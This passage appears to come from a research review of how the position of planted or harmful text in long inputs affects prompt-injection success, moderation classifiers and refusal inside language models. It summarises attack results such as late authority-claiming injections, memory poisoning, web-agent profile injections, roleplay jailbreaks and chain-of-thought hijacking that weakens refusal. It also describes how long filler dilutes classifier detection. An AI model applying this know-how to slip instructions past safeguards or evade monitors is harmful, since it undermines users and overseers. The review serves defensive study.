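BIPIA, by Yi and colleagues, was the first benchmark for this kind of attack. Its tasks include answering questions about emails, web pages, tables and code, and summarizing news articles. The researchers placed each attack instruction at the beginning, middle or end of the outside text. In a comparison of four models, instructions at the end succeeded most often, followed by those at the beginning and then those in the middle. This is the "lost in the middle" pattern with a stronger advantage for the end.

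Yi and colleagues suggest that models learn to give more weight to instructions at the end of the input because training examples usually put them there. Research on detectors supports the general idea that training can create a position bias. *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) reports that detectors trained on planted instructions at only one position did well at that position but much worse at others. Detectors trained on instructions in the middle generalized best to other positions.

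In BIPIA, attacks also succeeded more often when no user instruction followed the document. The prompts for summaries had no user instruction at the end, while those for emails, web pages and tables ended with the user's question. Averaged over 25 models, attacks succeeded 19.7% of the time in summaries and 6.2% to 7.7% in the other three tasks. A final question from the user may therefore reduce the influence of a planted instruction, but an extra instruction may also fit more easily into a summary than into an answer to a question.

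*LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested instructions planted in long papers, résumés, email threads and code, with 100 artificial examples of each. The documents ranged from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens. The default model was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the planted text claimed to come from someone in authority. Instructions in the middle or at the end generally succeeded more often than those at the front. In code review, the success rate rose from 53% at the front to 87% at the end.

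With 100 examples per position, that 34-point difference has a standard error of about 6 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Position had the clearest effect in code review and email summaries. Attacks on paper reviews and résumés already succeeded every time in the main test, so position could make little difference there. The positions also fell in different kinds of sections. In résumés, for example, the front was the education section, the middle was work experience and the end was a footnote.

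Liu, Jia and colleagues suggest that a late instruction is less likely to be overridden by the user's earlier one. If so, repeating the user's instruction after the document, a defence known as sandwiching, should help. They tested it, but it reduced attack success by no more than 4 points in any of the four tasks. The planted text may have still worked because it contained no instruction to abandon the user's task. For example, a fake message from a conference organizer can influence a paper review even if the user has just repeated the request for a review.

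A 2026 experiment found a very different pattern. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) examines planted text designed to corrupt what an agent remembers. It compares five positions under a defence against prompt injection, with an attack adapted to that defence. The following success rates are for attempts to change the model's behaviour:

| Place of the planted text | Kimi-K2.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the document | 6% | 3% |
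| A quarter of the way through | 61% | 8% |
| Halfway | 58% | 8% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 53% | 7% |
| After the document | 3% | 4% |

For Kimi-K2.6, the attack worked best inside the document and almost never worked at either end. This is the reverse of the U-shape in retrieval, and it contradicts a general rule that models follow later instructions more often. The defence may have contributed to the pattern, because text attached before or after a document may be easier to recognize as foreign than text surrounded by the document's own sentences. Running the same attack without the defence would help show whether position alone has this effect. For GPT-5.5, the attack's success rate was low at every position and varied little between them.

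For web agents, where the request appears on a page can matter more than how many tokens precede it. On the networking site in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), nearly all successful attacks on Llama 4 Maverick used the "About" section of a user profile. When the user's task sent agents to that section, attack success rose from 52% to 59%, though naming a location generally reduced success elsewhere. *Where You Inject Matters* (2026) varies only where an agent encounters the same planted text. It reports that placement affects success across different environments, which it calls the trust region effect.

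The evidence that late instructions have more effect therefore comes mainly from 2023 models and from Llama-3.1-8B. In Shah and colleagues' chat test, Llama-3.1-8B refused more harmful requests, and fulfilled fewer, when they came at the end. In Liu, Jia and colleagues' test, it obeyed planted instructions more often when they came late. Both results could arise if text near the end has more influence on the model. It would then be more likely to obey a late instruction to approve a code change, which gives it little reason to refuse, and more likely to recognize a late request for help with a crime as harmful and refuse it.

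This comparison counts against Shah and colleagues' suggestion that models give later instructions less priority, at least for Llama-3.1-8B. But the inputs differed in content, length and format. A stronger test would put openly harmful and apparently harmless instructions at the same places in the same documents, and record separately whether the model obeys, refuses or ignores them. If late text has more influence, moving instructions toward the end should make the model obey more of the harmless ones and refuse more of the harmful ones.

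## Tests of whether models notice harmful passages by position

A model can refuse a harmful request only if it notices the request and recognizes the harm. The experiments described so far measured this indirectly, through the model's response. Other studies ask a model to identify harmful text instead of acting on it, so its willingness to comply doesn't affect the score. In these studies, small chat models mostly detected harmful sentences best at the start of an input, while moderation classifiers generally did best at the start and end.

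### Finding hateful and offensive sentences

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) gave Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 numbered lists of sentences and asked for the numbers of the harmful ones. The sentences were mostly tweets and Wikipedia comments and came from three datasets, one each for hate speech, offensive language and toxic comments.

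In the position test, each list was 1,500 tokens long and a quarter of it was harmful. Sentences averaged 30 tokens, so a list had about 50 sentences, of which 12 or 13 were harmful. The researchers put the harmful sentences together in the first, middle or last third of the list, or spread them throughout. They ran each setting 128 times with newly sampled sentences.

Recall is the share of the harmful sentences that the model lists. A model could achieve perfect recall by listing every sentence, so the study also reports macro-F1, which penalizes false alarms. For each class of sentence, harmful or harmless, the F1 score is

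F1 = 2 × correct / (2 × correct + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. Suppose 12 of 50 sentences are harmful and the model lists ten, eight of them correctly. Its recall is 8/12, or 67%. Its F1 score is 16/22 ≈ 0.73 for harmful sentences and 72/78 ≈ 0.92 for harmless ones, so its macro-F1 is about 0.83.

In the study's charts, Llama-3's recall and macro-F1 were highest when the harmful sentences were at the start, lower when they were in the middle, and lowest when they were at the end. Qwen2.5 showed the same order. So did Mistral on hate speech, but it did slightly better on offensive and toxic sentences in the middle than at the start. Each position had about 1,600 harmful sentences per dataset, so a recall near 70% would have a standard error of about 1 percentage point if the answers were independent. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain more than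 small differences.

Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that Mistral did well in the middle because of sliding-window attention, in which each token attends only to a limited stretch of recent text. This is doubtful, because the original Mistral 7B had a window of 4,096 tokens, more than twice the length of these lists. They also say in their introduction that models sometimes do as well in the middle as at the start in longer contexts, but their position test used only one length, so it cannot show this.

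The lists filled less than a fifth of each model's context window. For inputs that short, Veseli and colleagues' retrieval results would predict a U-shape. The steady decline is closer to the prediction that models notice early requests best, but several features of the test could have produced the same decline.

### Other explanations for the advantage at the start

The instruction came before the list, so the first sentences were also the closest to the instruction. In Liu and colleagues' retrieval tests, the question came last, and models again used information near the question more easily than information in the middle. Putting the instruction after the list would show whether coming early or being near the instruction matters more. If models then did best on the last sentences, the advantage would come from being near the instruction.

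The answer format also favoured early sentences. The model had to list the numbers in ascending order, so if it stopped too soon, it would leave out sentences from the end. It may also have limited its answer to roughly the number of sentences it estimated were harmful. When Llama-3 saw the sentences one at a time, it flagged 71% of those in the hate speech dataset, although only 38% were hateful. In lists, it flagged close to the true proportion but found fewer of the harmful sentences. Ghorbanpour and Fraser suggest that a model can estimate from a list roughly how many sentences are harmful, but not which ones. If so, false alarms early in the list could use up the estimated number before the model reached harmful sentences at the end. Asking for the numbers in descending order would test both possibilities.

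The example in the prompt may also have helped slightly. For toxic comments, the example answer was "10, 16", both in the first third of a 50-sentence list. Copying those numbers would improve a model's score only when the harmful sentences were at the start. For hate speech, the example was "10, 32", which would favour the start and the middle equally. Copying could add at most two correct answers per list, so it could not explain a large difference.

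The sentences were also unrelated to one another. Ghorbanpour and Fraser chose this design to control the amount and position of harmful text, but acknowledge that it may make the task easier than following a continuous text. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a study of detectors for planted instructions, found that the content of the surrounding text can matter as much as its length. Placing an instruction in a coherent, harmless document lowered the detectors' scores, while meaningless padding of the same length raised them. One detector scored an instruction 0.523 on its own and 0.070 inside a document. A harmful sentence might therefore be harder to notice in a real document than in a random list, and the difference could vary with position.

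Recognizing an insult differs from recognizing a harmful request, because someone can ask politely for help with fraud and a hateful comment may ask for nothing. The harmful text was also unusually dense. When gathered in one third of the list, it made up about three quarters of that third, whereas a single request is a tiny part of a long input. In a separate test, the models found a smaller share of the harmful sentences as the researchers added harmless ones.

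Llama-3 found harmful sentences best when they were at the start of the input. If this also holds for harmful requests, it is harder to explain the chat results as a failure to notice the request, because the closely related Llama-3.1 refused least in Shah and colleagues' test when the request was at the start. Either the two tests measure different things, or Llama-3.1 noticed early requests and complied anyway.

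### Moderation classifiers

Many developers also check a chat model's inputs and outputs with a moderation classifier, a separate model that labels text as safe or unsafe. *LongGuard* tested 15 of these classifiers on harmful passages placed in Wikipedia text. The inputs ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and the passages appeared at the start, a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, or at the end.

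On average, the classifiers detected 76% of the unsafe inputs at 256 words but only 25% at 32,768. When copies of the harmful passage filled the whole input, detection fell only from 85% to 68%. The main cause of the drop was therefore that the passage made up a smaller share of longer inputs. But at any one length, the passage's share is the same wherever it appears, so share alone cannot explain differences between positions.

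Those differences were large. The following figures are the average recall at the two ends minus the average at the three inner positions:

| Text to classify | 256 words | 16,384 words |
|---|---|---|
| User prompts | 6.7 points | 30.9 points |
| Model replies | 0.1 points | 17.9 points |

In user prompts, the classifiers detected harmful passages better at the start and end than in the middle, the "lost in the middle" pattern. In model replies, they did best at the start and no better at the end than in the middle. *LongGuard* relates these patterns to the chat format, in which users tend to put instructions at either end of a message and signs of whether a reply is safe tend to appear at its beginning.

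Training data could also cause the pattern for prompts. Developers train these classifiers almost entirely on short texts, where a harmful request may be the whole input and so occupy both the start and the end. The training data would then include little harmful text with long harmless passages on both sides, much as some detectors in *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* were trained on only one position.

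One weakness of the design is that each passage appeared at only one position and one length, since the 30,400 test inputs were made from about 15,200 passages, each used with two kinds of filler. The test therefore compares different passages, some of which may have been easier to detect. If the passages were evenly distributed, there were about 150 harmful prompts at each position for each length, and the gap between the ends and the middle would have a standard error of up to 4 points. Differences between passages could explain the 7-point gap in short prompts, but not the 31-point gap in long ones.

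At 32,768 words, detection of harmful prompts at the end of the input fell from 55% to 31%, and the advantage of prompts at either end over those in the middle shrank. Inputs of that length are about 44,000 tokens, more than some models can process at once. Software that cuts off text at the limit would remove a passage at the end first, which might explain part of the fall. Some classifiers also answered in the wrong format on very long inputs, so not all failures at this length are failures to detect harm.

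Classifiers also differed widely, which the averages don't show. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, detection was 38 to 44 points higher at the ends than in the middle for NemotronReasoning-4B, GuardReasoner-8B and YuFeng-XGuard-8B. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B and PolyGuard-7B still performed well in long inputs. WildGuard-7B and ShieldGemma-9B had flat curves only because they detected almost nothing at any position.

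Filler on the same subject as the harmful passage raised average detection by 2 to 4 points compared with random filler. This agrees with Fu and colleagues' finding that related text made models safer, though the effect here was much smaller. The result also makes it less likely that related filler weakened refusal in Shah and colleagues' test by hiding the request. *LongGuard* ran six of its classifiers on inputs made with Shah and colleagues' method, with the request at the front, middle or end. The classifiers detected between 35% and 93% of these inputs, but *LongGuard* reports only combined results for the three positions.

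Position matters less for some detectors of planted instructions. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), a detector did best when the instruction was at the beginning and worst when it was in the middle, but its accuracy in the middle was 96.9% to 99.6%. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) used a detector that examines a text through a short moving window, so an instruction's position in the whole text should make little difference. With no false alarms, it caught 98.6% of planted instructions at the start of 100-word texts and 98.8% in the middle.

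*LongGuard* applied the same principle by splitting inputs into pieces and rejecting the whole input if the classifier flagged any piece. At 32,768 words, this raised the average F1 score for unsafe inputs from 0.40 to as much as 0.78. But each additional piece adds another chance of a false alarm, and at that length the method wrongly rejected 35% of harmless inputs with 512-word pieces and 75% with 64-word pieces.

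### Noticing harm without being asked

Chat models, unlike moderation classifiers, usually have a task other than finding harm. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether chat models notice harmful text while working on a harmless task. They asked six models to translate a text of about 500 tokens containing one hateful passage and four harmless ones. They put the hateful passage in each of the five positions and had people judge whether each response was harmful.

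Gemma, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 Turbo produced harmful translations most often when the harmful passage was between the first and last positions. Llama 3 peaked at 80% with the passage in third place, and Llama 2 at 51% with it in fourth. Vicuna and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had weaker safeguards, produced fewer harmful translations when the passage was in the middle than when it came first. The researchers read the responses and found that these two models had skipped the passage without refusing.

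Chu and colleagues explain both results as a trade-off. A model may overlook a passage in the middle and so not produce a harmful translation, or it may translate the passage without recognizing the harm. The results for the four better-protected models support the worry that harmful text is easier to hide in the middle. A harmful response to text in the middle is more likely in translation than in many other tasks, because the model has to work through every sentence. When the task was to write posts on the text's topic, most models still gave more harmful responses to passages in the middle, but the differences were small.

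The evidence is limited to short texts and to models from 2024 or earlier. Each position had only 94 passages, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. People also reasonably disagree about whether a model should refuse to translate hateful text, since a moderator or historian may need the translation.

In a separate test without added harmless passages, Chu and colleagues told the models to check the text for safety before translating it. The share of harmful responses fell from 100% to 28% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and to below 5% for the other five models. In more than 93% of cases, the models followed their own verdict, refusing the task if they had judged the text harmful. They could evidently recognize most of the harm, but often didn't unless asked.

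Tests that prompt a model to look for harm may therefore overestimate how much it notices in ordinary use. Adding the safety check to the translation test at each position would help show why the models did worse when the harmful passage was in the middle. If the check removed the difference between positions, the models could recognize harm equally well everywhere but were less likely to do so unprompted in the middle. If a difference remained, either the harm was harder to recognize in the middle even when the models were looking for it, or they recognized it and translated the passage anyway.

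## Measurements inside the model

Llama-3 detected harmful sentences best at the start of an input, but the closely related Llama-3.1 refused harmful requests least often when they appeared there. These results can both be true if recognizing harm and refusing are separate steps that happen at different tokens. Several groups have studied these steps by recording and changing models' internal states, mostly with short prompts.

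### What text after a request can change

Request-side states are the model's activations at the words of the request, and answer-side states are its activations at the tokens where the reply begins. Because of the causal mask, text after the request can change only the answer-side states, while text before it can change both.

| Request position | Request-side states | Answer-side states |
|---|---|---|
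| 0 (start) | Same as with no filler | Filler can change them |
| 0.5 (middle) | Only the first half of the filler can change them | All the filler can change them |
| 1 (end) | All the filler can change them | All the filler can change them, directly and through the request |

When Shah and colleagues lengthened the filler after a request at the start, Llama complied more often. That increase must therefore have come from later steps. With the request at the end, the filler could have made the harm harder to recognize, yet Llama refused more often. Either the filler did little damage to the model's internal states at the request, or placing the request next to the reply more than offset that damage.

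The argument has three limits. First, unchanged states at the request do not guarantee that later tokens use them equally. Second, some harm is not present at any one place in the input. With the fragments that Fu and colleagues used, for example, a model could assemble the harmful objective only at the last fragment or later. Third, the argument applies only to models with a causal mask, which excludes diffusion models such as Dream-7B.

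### Recognizing harm and refusing

Zhao and colleagues compared the states at two places in short prompts to Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2: the last token of the request and the last token of the chat template. At each place, they averaged the states for harmful requests that the model refused and for harmless requests that it accepted. They then looked at the model's mistakes and calculated which average each one resembled more:

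s = cos(h, μ₁) − cos(h, μ₂).

Here h is the state for one request, μ₁ is the average state for refused harmful requests, and μ₂ is the average state for accepted harmless ones. The function cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction. A positive s means the request looks more like a refused harmful one than an accepted harmless one.

At the last token of the request, the model's states for harmful requests it had wrongly accepted resembled those of the harmful group on average, and its states for harmless requests it had wrongly refused resembled those of the harmless group. At the last template token, just before the reply, the wrongly accepted requests resembled the harmless group and the wrongly refused ones resembled the harmful group. The states at the end of the request therefore mainly reflected whether it was harmful, while those just before the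 reply mainly reflected whether the model would refuse.

Many individual requests do not follow these averages. Zhao and colleagues also used the sign of the request-side score to classify harmful requests that the models had accepted. This method flagged 94% of them as harmful for Llama 2, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. The researchers acknowledge that zero may not be the best cutoff, but some of the accepted requests probably succeeded because the model had not detected the harm.

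To test whether the two signals have different effects, the researchers added a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, shifting the states towards the harmful group changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while shifting them in the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Without the added question, either shift could make Llama 3 refuse harmless requests, in up to 94% and 100% of cases respectively. A model can therefore refuse a request without judging it to be harmful.

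Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, found a similar separation in models that included the two from Shah and colleagues' position test. Roleplay prompts surround a request with a persona, a scenario and instructions. The researchers paired each harmful request with a harmless one on the same topic and in the same form, and subtracted the average state for the harmless requests from the average for the harmful ones. They then measured how much of this difference survived in the roleplay prompt:

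score = (δ · r) / (r · r),

where r is the difference in plain prompts and δ is the difference in roleplay prompts. A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong as before along the original direction, and 0 means that nothing remains along it.

When roleplay had stopped the model from refusing, the score in the later layers was 0.75 to 0.80 at the request but 0.09 to 0.14 at the tokens that open the reply. When the model still refused, the score at those opening tokens was 0.26 to 0.30. Most of the difference had disappeared in these cases too, so a weak signal at the start of the reply makes refusal less likely but does not rule it out.

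For the Llama and Qwen models, the plain prompts had a system message that the roleplay prompts lacked, which could have affected the scores. Gemma-2-9B had no system message with either type of prompt, and its scores followed the same pattern. When the model no longer refused, the score was 0.80 at the request and 0.11 at the start of the reply.

In another part of the study, the researchers held the system message constant and added instructions about the task and the answer format to prompts that already had a scenario. Harmful compliance rose by 54 points on average. Because these instructions came after the request, the causal mask prevented them from changing the request-side states, so the whole increase must have arisen later. But the instructions told the model how to respond, which ordinary filler does not do.

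Chowdhury and colleagues also changed answer-side states without changing the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced the outputs of three attention heads, which move information between tokens, with outputs recorded without the scenario. Harmful compliance fell by 56 points on requests they had set aside for testing. Other edits were less selective, and one increased refusals of harmless requests by 34 points in Llama and 87 points in Gemma, so these states influence refusal in general.

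*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) studied an attack that makes the model's reply open with words of agreement. In four models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, the attack reduced refusal rates for harmful requests from 63–100% to 0–5%. A probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal states, still gave the successful requests harm scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 1.

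Kwon points out that the causal mask guarantees the same probe score with and without the attack, because the attack adds text after the token where the probe takes its reading. The unchanged score is therefore not a finding, but the experiment does show that the models complied with requests whose harm they had represented strongly.

The probe read the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply. In the models Zhao and colleagues studied, the state at that position reflected refusal more than harm, so a high score may partly mean that the model was about to refuse. The probe's scores also depended on wording, and harmful requests phrased differently from its training examples averaged only 0.49.

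In a weaker version of the attack, the model still refused 41 of 70 requests. The harm scores predicted which requests it refused with an AUC of 0.63 to 0.72, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Recognizing harm therefore still seems to influence whether the model refuses when the pressure to comply is moderate.

Unlike Kwon's attack, filler after a request can alter the states at the closing tokens of the chat template, because it comes before them.

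### The tokens just before the reply

Those template tokens seem to play a large role in refusal. *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?* (Leong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared harmful requests with harmless ones of the same length in six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families. When the request was harmful, some attention heads at the last template token gave more weight to the template and less to the request.

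To test which part of the prompt the models relied on, the researchers then replaced the information that attention heads drew from one part of a harmful prompt with information recorded while the model processed a harmless one. Doing this for a few important heads moved the model strongly towards compliance when they were drawing from the template tokens, but had little effect when they were drawing from the words of the request.

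The words of the request could still have influenced the decision through the template tokens. These tokens come after the request, so their states already contained information about it, and the experiment left those states in place when it replaced the information from the request. The model likely bases its decision mainly on a summary of the request held in the template tokens.

*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested the effect of inserting template tokens again partway through a reply. It reports that the model's internal states at these tokens clearly separated harmful conversations from harmless ones, and did so better the further into the reply the tokens stood. The states at the generated words around them separated the two much less clearly. However, the reply itself contained harmful text, so the result does not show that the states at template tokens can reflect the harm in a request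 20,000 tokens earlier.

When the request is at the end of a long input, the template tokens follow it directly, as they did in these short prompts. Filler separates them when the request is at the start, so the template tokens have to draw the same information from further back. If they draw less of it, the model will refuse less often, even though its states at the request tokens are unchanged. This extends the short-prompt results to long inputs by inference.

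A weak harm signal at the start of a reply may also be hard to make up for later. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Kwon restored the signal in the first half of a short stretch of the reply, and refusal returned to 42%, about the same as when the signal was restored throughout the stretch (41%). Restoring it only in the second half brought refusal to just 6%, even at double strength.

Training may cause this. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) argues that once a training example has opened with a refusal, the words that follow are easy to predict, so the model learns little from them and safety training mainly changes the opening of replies. An agent starts a new turn, with new template tokens, after each tool result. This may be one reason agents sometimes refuse only after they have begun a task.

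### How a model can notice an early request and still comply

The probability c that a model complies with a request it has registered now divides into two parts. Let h be the probability that it recognizes the harm, and t the probability that recognizing the harm leads it to refuse. If it refuses only when it recognizes harm, then

c = 1 − h × t.

Text after the request can lower t without changing the request-side states that h depends on. The following invented numbers show how this could reverse the order of the two positions:

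| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the harm (h) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| Refuses once it recognizes the harm (t) | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Refuses (h × t) | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| Complies (c) | 0.52 | 0.28 |

This model would do better on a test of pointing out harmful text when that text is at the start of the input, but it would appear safer on a refusal test when the harmful request is at the end. The two Llama results have the same pattern, but they come from different versions of the model and very different inputs.

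The detection test also put its instruction before the sentences. Under the causal mask, that instruction could affect the states at every sentence, so the model could assess each sentence for harm while processing it. A harmful request at the start of a chat message has no such instruction before it, so the detection results may overstate h for ordinary requests.

Applying Chowdhury and colleagues' score to long inputs would test this account more directly. For a request at the start, the request-side score would be exactly 1, because nothing is added before the request and its states would be the same as in the plain prompt. If the account is right, the answer-side score would be much lower for requests at the start than at the end.

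Similar recordings could help explain why Qwen2.5 neither refused nor fulfilled many requests in the middle of the input. If it did not detect a request, its answer-side states should be nearly the same as when the filler contains no request. If it detected the request and gave an evasive answer, the states should differ.

### Attention spread over the filler

Shah and colleagues suggest that filler on the same subject draws attention away from a request. Simple arithmetic shows how this could work. In a single attention head, the share of attention that goes to the request is

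A = nᵣeᵃ / (nᵣeᵃ + n_f eᵇ),

where nᵣ and n_f are the numbers of tokens in the request and the filler, and a and b are their raw attention scores, assumed to be the same for every token in each. For a request of 100 tokens and filler of 20,000, equal scores give the request 0.5% of the attention. If the request's score is 5.3 higher, its share rises to 50%. If related filler then scores 2 higher than random filler, the share falls to 12%.

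This could explain why related prose weakened Llama's refusals more than random code did, but not why Llama refused more often when the request was at the end. The last template token attends to the same request and filler in both cases, so the request's share of attention would be equal unless order also had an effect.

Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, measured attention in a related attack, which gets a reasoning model to work at length on a harmless puzzle before answering a harmful request. In Qwen3-14B, they divided the latest token's attention to the request by its attention to the puzzle in the prompt. This ratio fell as the reasoning grew from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens, most clearly in layers 15 to 35 of the model's 40.

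Extra text alone cannot lower this ratio within a head, because it reduces attention to the request and the puzzle by the same factor. The later reasoning also cannot change the states at the prompt's tokens. Leaving aside any effect of position encodings, the latest token's attention must have shifted from the request toward the puzzle, perhaps because the model was still working on the puzzle.

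The measurement therefore supports the idea that a competing task attracts attention in addition to simply diluting it. Filler that gives the model nothing to do might not have this effect. The researchers also disabled some of the heads whose attention had shifted most, which weakened the refusal signal more than disabling random heads did. This shows that the heads contribute to refusal, but not that their shift in attention caused the weaker signal in long reasoning.

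The evidence for dilution is clearer in moderation classifiers. *LongGuard* traced most of their drop in performance on long inputs to the harmful passage's smaller share of the text. Added harmless text made the classifiers more likely to label an unsafe input as safe, while the share of safe text they labelled correctly fell by only 1.3 points on average. It is a conjecture that added harmless text also makes chat models less likely to refuse.

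### Distance to the answer

Zhao, Fu and colleagues also tracked a refusal signal over much longer distances. They first found a direction in Qwen3-14B's internal states that distinguished harmful from harmless instructions. Removing this direction raised the model's compliance with harmful instructions from 11% to 91%, so it had a real effect on refusal. The researchers then measured how strongly the state h at the final input token pointed in that direction v:

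R = h · v.

They did this with 1,000 to 47,000 tokens of harmless reasoning. R fell for harmful requests as the reasoning grew longer, especially in the later layers, but changed little for harmless requests. Zhao, Fu and colleagues report a similar pattern in GPT-OSS-20B.

This experiment is fairly direct evidence that a refusal signal can weaken as a request gets further from the answer. But each additional token of reasoning also made the input longer and the request a smaller part of it, and the added text was the model's own work on another task rather than a document supplied by the user. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the decline came from distance.

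GPT-oss-120b was safer at higher reasoning settings, so long reasoning does not always weaken refusal. This may be because its reasoning repeated the harmful material close to the answer, whereas reasoning about a puzzle puts more unrelated text between the harmful request and the answer.

Measuring R at the last template token for requests at both ends of inputs of different lengths would help separate distance from dilution. For a request of 100 tokens, the two explanations make these predictions:

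| Place of the request | Distance to the answer | Share of the input | R if only distance matters | R if only share matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, 10,000 tokens of filler | 10,000 | 1% | Lower | Lower |
| Start, 20,000 tokens of filler | 20,000 | 0.5% | Lowest | Lowest |
| End, 10,000 tokens of filler | 0 | 1% | Same as with no filler | Lower |
| End, 20,000 tokens of filler | 0 | 0.5% | Same as with no filler | Lowest |

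Llama's refusals suggest that share is not the only cause, because share was nearly the same at every position in the chat test. The experiment would also need recordings at the request itself, because a lower R with the request at the end could mean that the earlier filler had made the harm harder to recognize.

### Mismatch with short training prompts

It is still a conjecture that safety training carries over poorly to long inputs because its prompts are short. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that differences in training could explain why some models refused more as the input grew and others refused less, but this is also a conjecture. The internal measurements described above do not compare models that learned to refuse in short inputs with models that learned to refuse in long ones.

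Leong and colleagues' results make the idea plausible. In a short training prompt, the template comes right after the request, so a model can learn to refuse by drawing on words a few tokens back. Training may never require it to carry information about harm across thousands of tokens. If so, the mismatch is the reason distance matters, rather than a competing explanation. It would also explain why refusal declines less when the request comes at the end. Although the input is unusually long, the request, template and reply still follow one another as they did in training.

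Zhao and colleagues also found that training can change refusal while leaving recognition nearly intact. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models then began to accept harmful requests they had not seen in training, but their request-side harm scores hardly changed. The experiment weakened the link between recognition and refusal, but it did not test whether training can strengthen that link over long distances.

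To test the mismatch explanation, researchers could fine-tune two copies of a model on the same harmful requests and refusals, one with short prompts and the other with long harmless text after each request. If mismatch causes the position effect, the second copy should refuse harmful requests at the start of new long inputs almost as often as those at the end, and its answer-side signal should weaken less with distance. Both copies would also need training and testing on harmless requests in the same layouts, because a model could otherwise learn to refuse any long input.
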